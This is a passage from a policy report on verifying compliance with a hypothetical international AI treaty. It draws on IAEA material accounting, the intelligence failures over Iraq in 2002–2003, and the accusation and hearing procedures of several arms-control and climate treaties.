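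Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, conclude that inspectors can ignore false alarms when scheduling surprise visits to nuclear plants. Their model assumes that the inspector always clears up a false alarm, and that a false alarm harms the operator much less than cheating would benefit it. Neither assumption would be safe if a false alarm could become a public accusation.

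Avenhaus reports that arms-control officials often object to such models for assuming that a state may cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He answers that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating. A more serious difficulty is that the inspector has to know the state's gains and losses, and nobody can measure what a secret AI model is worth to a government. In his foreword to the 2020 book, the game theorist Akira Okada points out that questions of deterrence involve political values, while the best timing of inspections can depend on technical quantities alone.

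A state can also exploit the rules of the test. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers inspectors who must keep their false-alarm rate below 5 percent whatever lawful arrangement the host country chooses. The host can pick the arrangement that forces them to set the highest alarm threshold, which minimises their chance of detecting a diversion. A data centre operator might similarly fill ordinary weeks with lawful batch jobs that resemble training.

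A state could also cheat in instalments. In an older model, the inspected party cheats at most once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends that model to a party that may cheat repeatedly and earns the largest reward once it has enough material for a bomb. Splitting a banned training run into several shorter ones would fit this pattern.

### How the IAEA tests for missing material

The IAEA's statistical tests start from the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA (2022) sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, in its *Safeguards Glossary*.

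At the end of each accounting period, the operator of a plant compares its books with the stock on hand:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the gap between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely zero, because every measurement contains some error. The agency therefore estimates the gap's standard deviation, the typical size of the error, and checks whether the gap is larger than two or three standard deviations. It usually sets the false-alarm probability low, for example at 1 percent, partly to limit the false leads its staff must investigate.

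A gap that fails this test is "statistically significant", meaning that measurement error alone probably doesn't explain it. A 1 percent false-alarm rate doesn't make diversion 99 percent likely, because the test doesn't account for how common diversion is. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the material may also have stayed inside the plant without being measured.

The method works less well at large plants. For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent. If the plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the standard deviation is 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. An alarm set at a loss of 20 kilograms would catch the theft of 8 kilograms about 12 percent of the time, and would sound about 2 percent of the time when nothing was missing. The likelihood ratio is roughly 5, so with a base rate of 1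 in 100, an alarm would mean a 5 percent chance of diversion. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise doubted that accounting alone could reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth a year at large plants. Seals and cameras help, but the office found their contribution very hard to quantify, so an analyst has no likelihood ratio for them.

A diverter who knows the size of the error can take small amounts that stay within it, or adjust the figures for waste until the gap looks normal. The IAEA therefore also tracks the running total of the gap over several periods.

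Passing a test may be only weak evidence of compliance. When the agency samples items, its standard plans aim for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent. If a test catches 20 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant sites, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 20, which makes it slightly stronger evidence than an alarm from the detector in the worked example. The absence of an alarm lowers a 1 percent probability of violation only to 0.8 percent.

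The IAEA uses graded labels for what its inspectors find. A discrepancy is an inconsistency within the operator's records, or between those records and the state's reports or the inspectors' observations. Many have innocent causes. If a discrepancy involves a significant gap in the material balance, the agency classifies it as a possible anomaly. Anomalies include possible signs of diversion or misuse, as well as anything that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Examples include refused access, tampering with equipment and unreported changes to a plant. None of these labels is a finding of non-compliance or corresponds to a particular probability.

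### Counting chips and computation

The accounting equation applies to chips almost unchanged. If Norland starts the year with 4,000 chips, receives 200, scraps 150 and has 3,950 at the end, 100 are missing. The statistical test does not apply, however, because chips are separate items with serial numbers. The IAEA expects a gap of zero for such items and investigates any other result.

Its sampling formula would also be useful, since a state could replace real chips with dummies. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one dummy among N chips, of which D are dummies, inspectors need to test about

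n = N × (1 − 0.1^(1/D)).

Inspectors would have to test 537 of Norland's 4,000 chips if 16 were dummies, but only 58 if 160 were. Both numbers hold only if the test always recognises a dummy.

Inspectors would have to estimate the amount of computation, as they do with plutonium powder, rather than count it as they would chips. If they could account for Norland's 10^25 operations a month with a standard deviation of 1 percent, or 10^23 operations, a banned run of 10^24 operations would create a discrepancy of ten standard deviations. A run of 10^23 operations, the ceiling for retraining an old model, would create a discrepancy of only one, and an alarm set at two standard deviations would catch it only about 16 percent of the time.

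Power meters can't yet provide that accuracy, and the errors would be hard to handle with the IAEA's test. That test assumes that errors scatter around zero in a known way, and the agency estimates their size from a long history of paired measurements by operators and inspectors. No such history exists for computation. Much of the uncertainty also comes from things the operator controls, such as the number format, so it wouldn't behave like random scatter. Inspectors can also reweigh a plant's remaining plutonium if they doubt the first result, but after a computation finishes they can check only whatever files and records the operator kept.

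A treaty could define a significant quantity of computation, and the MIRI draft's limits already serve that purpose. But the treaty's members would have to keep lowering the figure as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year.

The labels need the least adaptation. Inspectors can record Norland's two days without job logs as a discrepancy and ask about them. They can record tampering with the meter as an anomaly, even if they don't know how many operations the chips performed.

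## Testing accusations from intelligence agencies: Iraq, 2002–2003

The rival government in the Norland case says it has intelligence that confirms a secret training run. The treaty organisation can't ignore such a claim, because its own inspectors mostly see what Norland has declared. An undeclared site has no treaty meter on its power supply, so finding the site may take an intercepted phone call, a defector or a satellite photograph. Governments control these sources, and the governments that watch a country most closely tend to be its rivals.

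Before the 2003 war, UN inspectors had to test intelligence agencies' accusations against Iraq. Security Council resolution 1441 had given Iraq a last chance to show that it had disarmed, and inspections resumed in November 2002 after a four-year gap. The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles above a permitted range.

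UNMOVIC had 84 inspectors in Iraq at the end of February 2003, and about a dozen countries had given it information, according to a United Nations press release (2003). Blix told the Security Council that month that inspectors in such a closed society needed information from defectors and intelligence agencies, but had to analyse it critically. One tip had already led inspectors to documents, according to the 2016 report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, chaired by Sir John Chilcot.

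The United States and Britain, which were both preparing to invade Iraq, were among the governments that supplied intelligence. Three of the claims circulating at the time later proved false. These cases show how errors get through and which checks catch them, but they can't show how often intelligence is wrong, because they became famous for being false.

### The Niger documents

One claim was that Iraq had agreed to buy 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, from Niger. The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) gives the fullest account of this claim. Its author was a presidential commission on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, usually called the Silberman–Robb commission after its chairmen.

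In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about an alleged deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One contained what the service described as the verbatim text of the agreement. The story seemed plausible because earlier reports had mentioned an Iraqi ambassador's planned visit to Niger. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired American ambassador, to Niger to ask about it. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no sale. He remembered meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to expand trade, which he took to mean uranium, but he had let the matter drop.

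An Italian journalist gave the papers themselves to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted they were genuine. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for several months. In the meantime, they kept answering officials' questions about the deal without mentioning those doubts. On 28 January 2003, President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa.

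The IAEA received the papers in February, after what Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* describes as months of pleading. ElBaradei explained how the agency tested them in his 7 March statement to the Security Council, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. The agency put the allegation to the governments of Iraq and Niger, and both denied it. Iraq also described its relations with Niger, including an official's visit in February 1999 that might have started the story. The inspectors then compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the suspect papers with those of genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government. Outside experts agreed with the result.

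The comparison exposed crude mistakes. A letter dated October 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, and the president's signature on another letter was an obvious fake. The Silberman–Robb commission adds that the letterheads and stamps were wrong, that the agreement cited an outdated law, and that one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. According to Prospect, the IAEA team recognised the forgery within a few hours. The check required only the papers and some genuine letters for comparison, and the CIA could have begun it in October 2002.

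ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were not authentic and that the specific allegations based on them were unfounded. Four days later, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), an internal memo, said that the agency did "not dispute" his conclusion. The memo also said that the United States had expressed concern about the documents when it handed them over, and had told the inspectors that it couldn't confirm the reports. The president's speech had not included such a warning. The CIA recalled the three original reports in April, after the invasion.

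A forged document doesn't prove that the underlying story is false, and ElBaradei promised to follow up any further evidence. A British review under Lord Butler concluded in 2004 that the claim about Iraq seeking African uranium was well founded, because Britain had other intelligence about the 1999 visit. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no sign that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It did find a record of a Ugandan businessman offering Iraq uranium in 2001, which the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi had turned down, citing the sanctions.

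### The aluminium tubes

The second claim was about high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres in diameter. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of them, and obtained samples when a shipment was intercepted. The CIA believed Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium used in bombs. Iraq said the tubes were for artillery rockets.

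The tubes became the main evidence for the judgement that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. That judgement appeared in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were more likely for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The Army's experts on conventional weapons disagreed with both departments, which made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges.

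The Silberman–Robb commission found that the Army's experts had not known the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. Iraq had declared the rocket to inspectors in 1996, and the Department of Energy had described its tubes in detail in August 2001. Those tubes had the same material, diameter and wall thickness as the new ones. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already concluded that the new tubes were for centrifuges.

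Technical tests did not settle whether the tubes were meant for centrifuges. A laboratory found that centrifuges made from them could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these machines to produce one bomb's worth a year, and it had tried to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Department of Energy noted that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many centrifuges. A CIA contractor then spun some tubes to see whether they would break. The first results from a second round of tests suggested that the tubes were too weak, but the contractor issued a correction, and the CIA and the Department of Energy disagreed about what it meant.

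All the agencies accepted that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. But this would also have been true of tubes made for rockets, so it gave almost no help in deciding which explanation was right. In the terms of the last section, its likelihood ratio was close to one. The IAEA looked for evidence that would differ between the two explanations. If Iraq was building rockets, there should be years of paperwork, and that paperwork should explain the odd features of the order.

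Iraq handed over design documents, procurement records, committee minutes and samples. The inspectors checked these against one another and against interviews with the people involved, and reconstructed how the specifications had changed. Before 1987, engineers had measured a few imported rockets and used the results to set the permitted margins of error. Their copies performed badly, the project stalled repeatedly, and each new committee altered the requirements. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) described a 14-year struggle in which repeated failures led officials to ask for better and more expensive metal. This history explained the tight margins that had made the CIA suspicious.

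The IAEA also asked a team of centrifuge specialists (two Americans, two Britons and a French citizen) what Iraq would have had to do to turn the tubes into centrifuges. They judged it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the necessary redesign. ElBaradei therefore told the Council that the purchases were probably unrelated to centrifuges, although the IAEA would continue to investigate.

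US Secretary of State Colin Powell was not persuaded. He replied that a European country had supplied evidence that unguided rockets could not justify such narrow margins. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation and found no design for a centrifuge of that size. But rockets did not fully explain why Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still trying to import the better ones. The group attributed this mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers who feared their superiors. A true explanation can leave some facts unexplained, so a body that requires an explanation for every fact may never clear an innocent state.

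ElBaradei reported that many of Iraq's attempts to buy tubes and magnets had still violated UN sanctions, whatever Iraq wanted them for. A finding that these attempts breached sanctions could have been correct even though a finding that Iraq had a nuclear programme would have been false.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The third claim, that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories, came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. German intelligence passed his account to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Those reports were the main reason the October 2002 estimate said with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

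The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, the Iraqi source. The Pentagon's collectors thought their job was to pass on his reports and the analysts' job was to establish whether he was reliable, so they made no attempt to do so themselves. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. It was, and American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work. But this didn't show that the plant existed, because a chemical engineer like Curveball could describe a plausible one that nobody had built.

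American intelligence agencies had warnings that Curveball might be unreliable. In 2000 an American official who met him for a medical check noticed that he had a hangover and was surprised that he spoke excellent English, because his handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of a fabricator, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite images also showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive the satellites.

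The October 2002 estimate cited several sources for Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons laboratories, but all but one had supplied only a single report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of these single-report sources was a fabricator. Because it never recalled his report, his claim appeared again in the estimate and in Powell's speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Another of these sources took back his story after the war.

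The argument inside the CIA peaked at a meeting in December 2002. An officer from the division that dealt with the German intelligence service said that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, accurate and confirmed by others. The officer objected that this confirmation showed only that Curveball had visited certain places, not that he had seen weapons work there, and that he could have found some of his facts in public sources. The analyst's view prevailed, and a memo about the meeting played down the doubts. The Silberman–Robb commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed them on to Powell. The agency's director and his deputy both denied that anyone had clearly warned them, but the division chief said he had spoken to both men.

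UN inspectors could do little to test the claim that Iraq had mobile production units. An empty building was weak evidence against it, because a laboratory on a lorry could have been driven away before they arrived. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence of such units, but that checking road traffic would require more staff and Iraq's help.

Investigators disproved the story after the invasion by checking Curveball's background. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the programme began. The people he named as its designers had never heard of him. He said he had witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. The CIA at first described two trailers captured by American officers as probable weapons plants, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that they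 almost certainly made hydrogen. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports and suspected that he had invented the story to gain asylum.

### Why suspicion was reasonable

Many governments had good reasons to distrust Iraq. Powell reminded the Council on 7 March that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from clearing Iraq when it learned of the secret nuclear programme. American intelligence had also underestimated the programme. In 1995, after inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had made about 30,000 litres of biological agents before the 1991 war and loaded some of them into bombs and missile warheads. Given this history, governments were right in 2002 to start with a high estimate of the chance that Iraq had hidden weapons.

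Iraq's conduct in 2003 gave further grounds for doubt. On 27 January Blix reported that Iraq had let inspectors into every site they wanted to see but had not done enough to answer their questions. "It is not enough to open doors," he said (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003). Questions about anthrax and the nerve agent VX remained open, and he said that Iraq appeared not to have accepted disarmament even then (RFE/RL, 2003). UNMOVIC asked 28 people for private interviews over the winter, and all refused. Blix later told the British inquiry that he had believed at the time that Iraq still had forbidden weapons (The Conversation, *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*).

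By 7 March, Iraq was cooperating more. Ten people had accepted private interviews on UNMOVIC's terms, and Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles of a type that exceeded the permitted range. Blix said that these recent steps did not amount to the "immediate" cooperation the Council had demanded, and that resolving the remaining questions would take months rather than weeks or years.

ElBaradei reported that his inspectors had visited 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". They had taken air, water and soil samples and, in the previous three weeks, driven some 2,000 kilometres with radiation detectors. He added that Iraqi industry had decayed badly, which would have made a revival harder. He still wanted monitoring to continue, because any verification leaves some uncertainty and Iraq had a record of poor cooperation. In February he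 had told the Council that inspectors could assess whether a nuclear programme existed even without a country's full cooperation, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*.

The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, so it couldn't account for the quantities ten years later. In the group's view, Saddam wanted relief from sanctions but also wanted to appear strong, so he gave up the weapons but continued to obstruct inspectors. Obstruction is evidence of a violation only to the extent that compliant states are less likely to obstruct.

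### How the intelligence agencies went wrong

The Silberman–Robb commission considered it reasonable for the agencies to suspect Iraq, but blamed them for turning that suspicion into a presumption and fitting the evidence to it. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed, reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. No such source existed, so no available evidence could have changed their minds.

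The CIA treated evidence against the presumption as evidence of deception. It called Iraq's rocket explanation a cover story. In one memo, it noted that UN inspectors had searched for mobile laboratories for years without success, and took this to mean that Iraq had hidden them well. That reasoning breaks the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that the laboratories exist and thinks a search would have an even chance of finding them if they exist. If the search finds nothing, she should be 67 percent sure, and after a second independent search also fails, 50 percent. Good reason to think that Iraq hides things well should make her confidence fall more slowly, but it can't make it rise.

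Uncertainty also disappeared when analysts based one judgement on another. The estimate that Iraq might have up to 500 tons of chemical agents relied largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on what its factories could produce. As with missing chip-hours, such a gap limits what a state could have, but doesn't show that it has anything. One chemical weapons specialist told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq had little. Curveball's reports of biological weapons then persuaded them otherwise, because they thought a country hiding those would probably hide chemical ones too. Readers of the estimate couldn't see that its judgement on chemical weapons depended partly on these reports, which were false.

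Analysts can mistake an increase in monitoring for an increase in activity, and this could easily happen under an AI treaty. In 2002, analysts studying satellite images saw more lorry movements at Iraqi ammunition depots and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. The United States had more than doubled its imaging of suspected weapons sites since 2001, but the analysts did not know how large the increase was. Much of the apparent rise in activity may have resulted from the additional photographs. If an AI treaty body doubled its meter readings at Norland after a tip, it would likewise record more oddities even if nothing at the site had changed.

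The official reports made all this hard to notice. The October estimate called Curveball "credible", which meant only that his story was technically plausible, but a minister would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy. The president's daily briefings repeated similar claims, which gave the impression of new confirmation even when the reports came from the same source. The reports did include some dissent, notably about the tubes. But the Department of Energy's dissent was odd, because the department rejected the main evidence for a nuclear programme and still agreed, partly because of the Niger story, that the programme existed. One of its analysts later conceded that the department had not wanted to deny the programme's existence before a war.

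The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement. Cirincione (2005), in *You Can't Handle the Truth*, thought it had hardly looked for any. The commission did not question the president or vice-president, and its own report described two CIA analysts who lost their posts after pressing for corrections in 2003. Cirincione also asked why the same managers and methods had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001. The commission had a partial answer, since the tubes and Curveball's reports were new, but they don't fully explain why the estimates carried fewer caveats as war approached. The treaty body should probably assume that both poor analysis and political convenience can distort what a government sends it.

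The British inquiry reached similar conclusions about a separate set of agencies. According to its *Executive Summary*, neither the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, nor the policy makers ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons or programmes. They dismissed Iraq's statements that it had none as part of a strategy of denial. The committee also tested Iraq partly against the claims in the government's dossier of September 2002, so Iraq could in effect pass only by admitting to weapons it didn't have. The inquiry concluded that the committee should have formally reassessed its judgements after Blix's report of 14 February, or at the latest after his report of 7 March. In a summary quoted in The Independent's *Intelligence on WMDs exaggerated to justify going to war, inquiry finds*, Chilcot said that the flawed intelligence had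 not been challenged and should have been.

### The war went ahead

American forces entered Iraq on 20 March 2003, thirteen days after ElBaradei's report and nine days after the CIA memo. The IAEA had been right about both the documents and the tubes, and had made its findings public before the invasion.

The IAEA's findings made little difference partly because the case for war did not depend on them. On the day of the report, a State Department official told VOA that the Niger finding did not undercut the overall credibility of the American charges (*ElBaradei Dismisses Allegations Iraq Tried to Import Uranium from Niger*, 2003). The IAEA had cleared Iraq only of nuclear work, while UNMOVIC still had questions about chemical and biological weapons. Britain's foreign secretary could also point out that nobody in the Council had claimed Iraq was in full compliance.

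Military timing mattered too. Blix had asked for months more of inspections, but the Iraq Inquiry shows that by 11 March President Bush was determined not to postpone the attack. The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its last chance, but failed to win enough support in the Council and withdrew it on 17 March. Most Council members still thought that inspections could disarm Iraq peacefully. Even if a verification body shows that an accusation is false, it can't stop a powerful accuser from acting on it.

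### Yellow rain and Kumchang-ri

An earlier American accusation lasted longer. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons in South-East Asia, where refugees described a "yellow rain" falling from aircraft. The physical evidence was then essentially a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which one laboratory had found the toxins. American and British government laboratories later tested many more samples and could not confirm the result. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots were largely pollen and matched the droppings of wild honeybees. Some former officials still defend the accusation, and the United States never formally withdrew it. Haig had made it publicly before other laboratories had repeated the test, which made it harder to withdraw.

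The suspicions about Kumchang-ri in North Korea had a better outcome. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that a large underground site there would house a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, in violation of a 1994 agreement to freeze such work. After months of negotiation, North Korea let an American team visit in May 1999. The team found unfinished and mostly empty tunnels. The State Department announced that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant, and that its layout was unsuitable for a reactor. Inspectors found nothing new on a second visit a year later.

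The claim about Kumchang-ri was easier to test than Curveball's because it named a fixed place and a type of plant too large to hide or quickly remove. American experts inspected the site themselves, so Washington had little reason to doubt their findings. But the visit cleared only that site. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a separate effort to enrich uranium, and the 1994 agreement collapsed.

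### Checking intelligence about secret AI projects

Suppose the treaty organisation presses Norland's rival for details. The rival produces a memo in which the data centre's operator orders a secret training run, and says an engineer has confirmed it. The Iraq cases suggest how inspectors should handle this evidence.

Inspectors should insist on seeing the memo itself, since a summary or transcript can't reveal a forged signature. They can then compare it with the operator's genuine correspondence, checking names, job titles, dates and layout, as the IAEA did with the letters from Niger. This check is weaker than it was in 2003, because a forger with a current language model and a few real emails is unlikely to get a weekday wrong or name a manager who left years ago. Inspectors will have to rely more on records that the forger doesn't control, such as the electricity company's bills, the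 chip supplier's sales ledger, or backups held by another firm.

Inspectors also need to know where the information in each report came from, so that they don't count a shared source twice. If the engineer supplied the memo, for example, his confirmation adds little. A government that won't name its informant can at least say whether another government is using the same person. It can also tell the inspectors who has questioned him, whether anyone doubts him and what he stands to gain. If it later stops trusting him, it should withdraw every report that used his information, and the treaty body should correct every assessment that relied on those reports.

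The body itself might interview the engineer, preferably in another country. If the rival refuses, inspectors can still use his story to decide where to look, but Curveball's case is a strong argument against counting it towards a finding of breach. (Evidence that the body has seen but Norland has not is a separate problem.) Intercepts need similar care. An intelligence official quoted in the Australian Parliament's inquiry into the Iraq intelligence explained that an intercept can show what two people are saying to each other, but not whether it is true.

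Inspectors should test Norland's innocent explanation as thoroughly as the accusation. The operator says the chips processed a backlog of documents, so inspectors should look for the order that created the backlog, the customer and the bill, and then rerun part of the job. This is the equivalent of obtaining the rocket specifications, which the CIA declined to do. Giving the task to specialists from several countries, including the accuser's, would help, as would letting them publish a dissent alongside the main conclusion.

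Before the visit, the inspectors should write down what they expect to find if the rival's accusation is true and what they expect if it is false. They should also agree on how much finding no trace of a new model would lower their estimate of the probability of a breach. Otherwise, they may conclude from finding nothing that Norland is good at hiding things. If no finding could lower their estimate, the visit can't test the accusation.

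An AI inspection will often settle less than the visit to Kumchang-ri did. The chips at Norland are lawful, and inspectors who arrive in May will find 4,000 of them whether or not anyone used them to train a forbidden model in March. An operator can copy a model onto a few drives and delete the logs within hours. The IAEA was able to spend about three months investigating the tubes because the tubes and the paperwork still existed. AI inspectors would need to secure the logs and saved files as soon as a tip arrives, before they know whether to believe it. An order to preserve records needs little evidence because, like a request for an explanation, it does little harm.

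## Notifying the accused state and hearing its answer

Once inspectors have secured Norland's logs, someone has to tell Norland what it is suspected of and give it a chance to answer. The answer may be the most useful evidence in the case, because only the operator knows why the chips ran at full load for six days. But Norland could use the time before its answer is due to hide evidence, and it may be unable to answer properly unless the accuser reveals how it got its information.

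### Who opens a case and what the notice contains

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can ask another to explain a suspicious matter. The nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, lets a member ask the suspected state directly, ask the treaty organisation's Director-General for relevant information, or have the Executive Council question the state. Under the MIRI draft, any party can raise a concern, and must notify the accused state, the Director-General and the Council. Under the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, expert teams reviewed each country's emissions reports and could refer a problem to the compliance committee, so no government had to accuse another.

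Governments often avoid the formal routes. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, describe how Britain handled its doubts about other members in the first six years of the chemical weapons treaty. It raised them privately with the states concerned, usually got a written reply, and often held follow-up talks. Some states corrected their declarations or invited British officials to visit a site. In other cases Britain accepted that it would never be certain, because accurate information about past activities no longer existed.

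A private question would be a sensible first step with Norland, because it lets an honest state fix a clerical error without facing a public charge. But the question needs a written record, or nobody can later establish when the deadline began or what the charge was. After Sergei and Yulia Skripal were poisoned in England in 2018, Britain questioned Russia through diplomatic channels. Russia replied that Britain should have supplied "material evidence" and used the formal procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

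Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state requesting a challenge inspection must identify the site, the provision it thinks the accused state has broken, the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach, and the information behind the suspicion. The MIRI draft has no such list. A useful notice to Norland would give the dates in March, the number of chips, the estimated amount of training, and the limit or reporting duty at issue. If the notice mentioned only "undeclared AI activity", Norland could do little except deny it.

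A precise question doesn't guarantee a useful reply. When 45 states used the formal procedure over the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, they asked what Russia had done about the incident, but not whether the Russian state was responsible. Russia questioned whether the nerve agent had been used at all and sent back questions about Navalny's treatment in Germany. In 2023 Germany and six other states asked directly whether Russia had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine. Russia denied it and again responded with a request of its own. According to Chalmers and Wingo, neither exchange had settled anything by May 2024.

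Accusers can abuse the procedure too. In 2022 Russia called a formal meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. It submitted 23 working papers, 13 of which were versions of its original questions, and kept adding new ones. The United States complained that some of the evidence Russia had sent beforehand was too blurred to read. A treaty could limit this by fixing the charge when the notice goes out and treating any new allegation as a new case with its own deadline.

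### Time to answer

The deadlines in these procedures differ widely. The table shows how much training Norland's chips could do before its answer was due, at the rate assumed earlier.

| Procedure | Time to answer | Training possible at Norland |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban treaty | 48 hours | 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| MIRI draft | 5 days | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
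| Kyoto Protocol, enforcement branch | 10 weeks | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

Norland could complete a run above the MIRI draft's ban threshold within any of these periods except the first. Scher and colleagues halved the chemical weapons treaty's ten days to five because AI moves quickly, and they think even five may be too long. The accused state must also acknowledge the notice within 36 hours. Scher and colleagues hope the process is fast enough that other members will wait for a ruling before resorting to sabotage or force.

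Five days gives even an honest state little time to document its answer, though. Norland would have to find the customer's order, the invoices and the job records, and perhaps repeat some of the work. It could reasonably give a first account in five days and supply the documents later, as long as inspectors can see what the chips are doing in the meantime.

### Inspections and the draft report

If the answer doesn't satisfy the accuser, the next step is usually a visit. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state can't refuse a challenge inspection. The Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. To protect secrets unrelated to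 chemical weapons, it may then negotiate how much of the site inspectors see. Up to 108 hours can pass between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site.

No state has ever requested such an inspection. The test ban treaty makes inspections harder to obtain, because at least 30 of the Council's 51 members must approve each one. The accuser must also report what clarification it obtained, or explain why it didn't seek any. Chalmers and Wingo cite a warning from the US National Academy of Sciences that the Council might demand so much evidence that it never approves an inspection.

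Once the Council approves a challenge inspection under the MIRI draft, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may search people and vehicles that leave. A country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The Council decides by consensus, however, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Another version of the text, *Article X*, requires only a majority, but on a council of two that still means both members. A council of two also couldn't bar the accuser and the accused from voting, as the chemical weapons treaty does, because a dispute between the two would leave nobody to vote.

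The MIRI draft requires both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. This protects the accused state from a team chosen by its rival, but it would also let the accused state delay the inspection by rejecting one name after another. The draft therefore has the technical body keep lists of inspectors approved in advance.

Norland's own experts also need to be able to check the results. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the inspected state may keep part of every sample inspectors take, so its own laboratory can repeat the analysis. The equivalent for a data centre would be an identical copy of the seized logs and files, with a digital fingerprint that lets both sides detect any later change. Norland's engineers could also attend when inspectors rerun the disputed jobs.

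Under the chemical weapons treaty, the inspected state sees the draft of the final report no later than 20 days after a challenge inspection. It can ask the inspectors to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, and they attach its written comments to the final version. MIRI's draft AI treaty provides none of these rights. If the accused state could read the draft report, it would catch simple mistakes, such as an inspector comparing a power record in local time with job logs in universal time and concluding that the chips had been busy when no job was running.

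### The Kyoto Protocol's hearing

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch, the part of its compliance committee that could impose penalties, had the most developed procedure of the four. The committee first had up to three weeks to screen out trivial and unfounded complaints. The accused state then had ten weeks to submit a written defence and could ask for a hearing, normally in public, where it could present expert testimony. The branch had to give the state all the information it considered and let the state comment on it.

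Within four weeks of the hearing, the branch either dropped the case or issued a preliminary finding of non-compliance with its reasons. The state then had ten weeks to respond, after which the branch had four weeks to reach a final decision, which it published. If the state did not respond, the preliminary finding became final.

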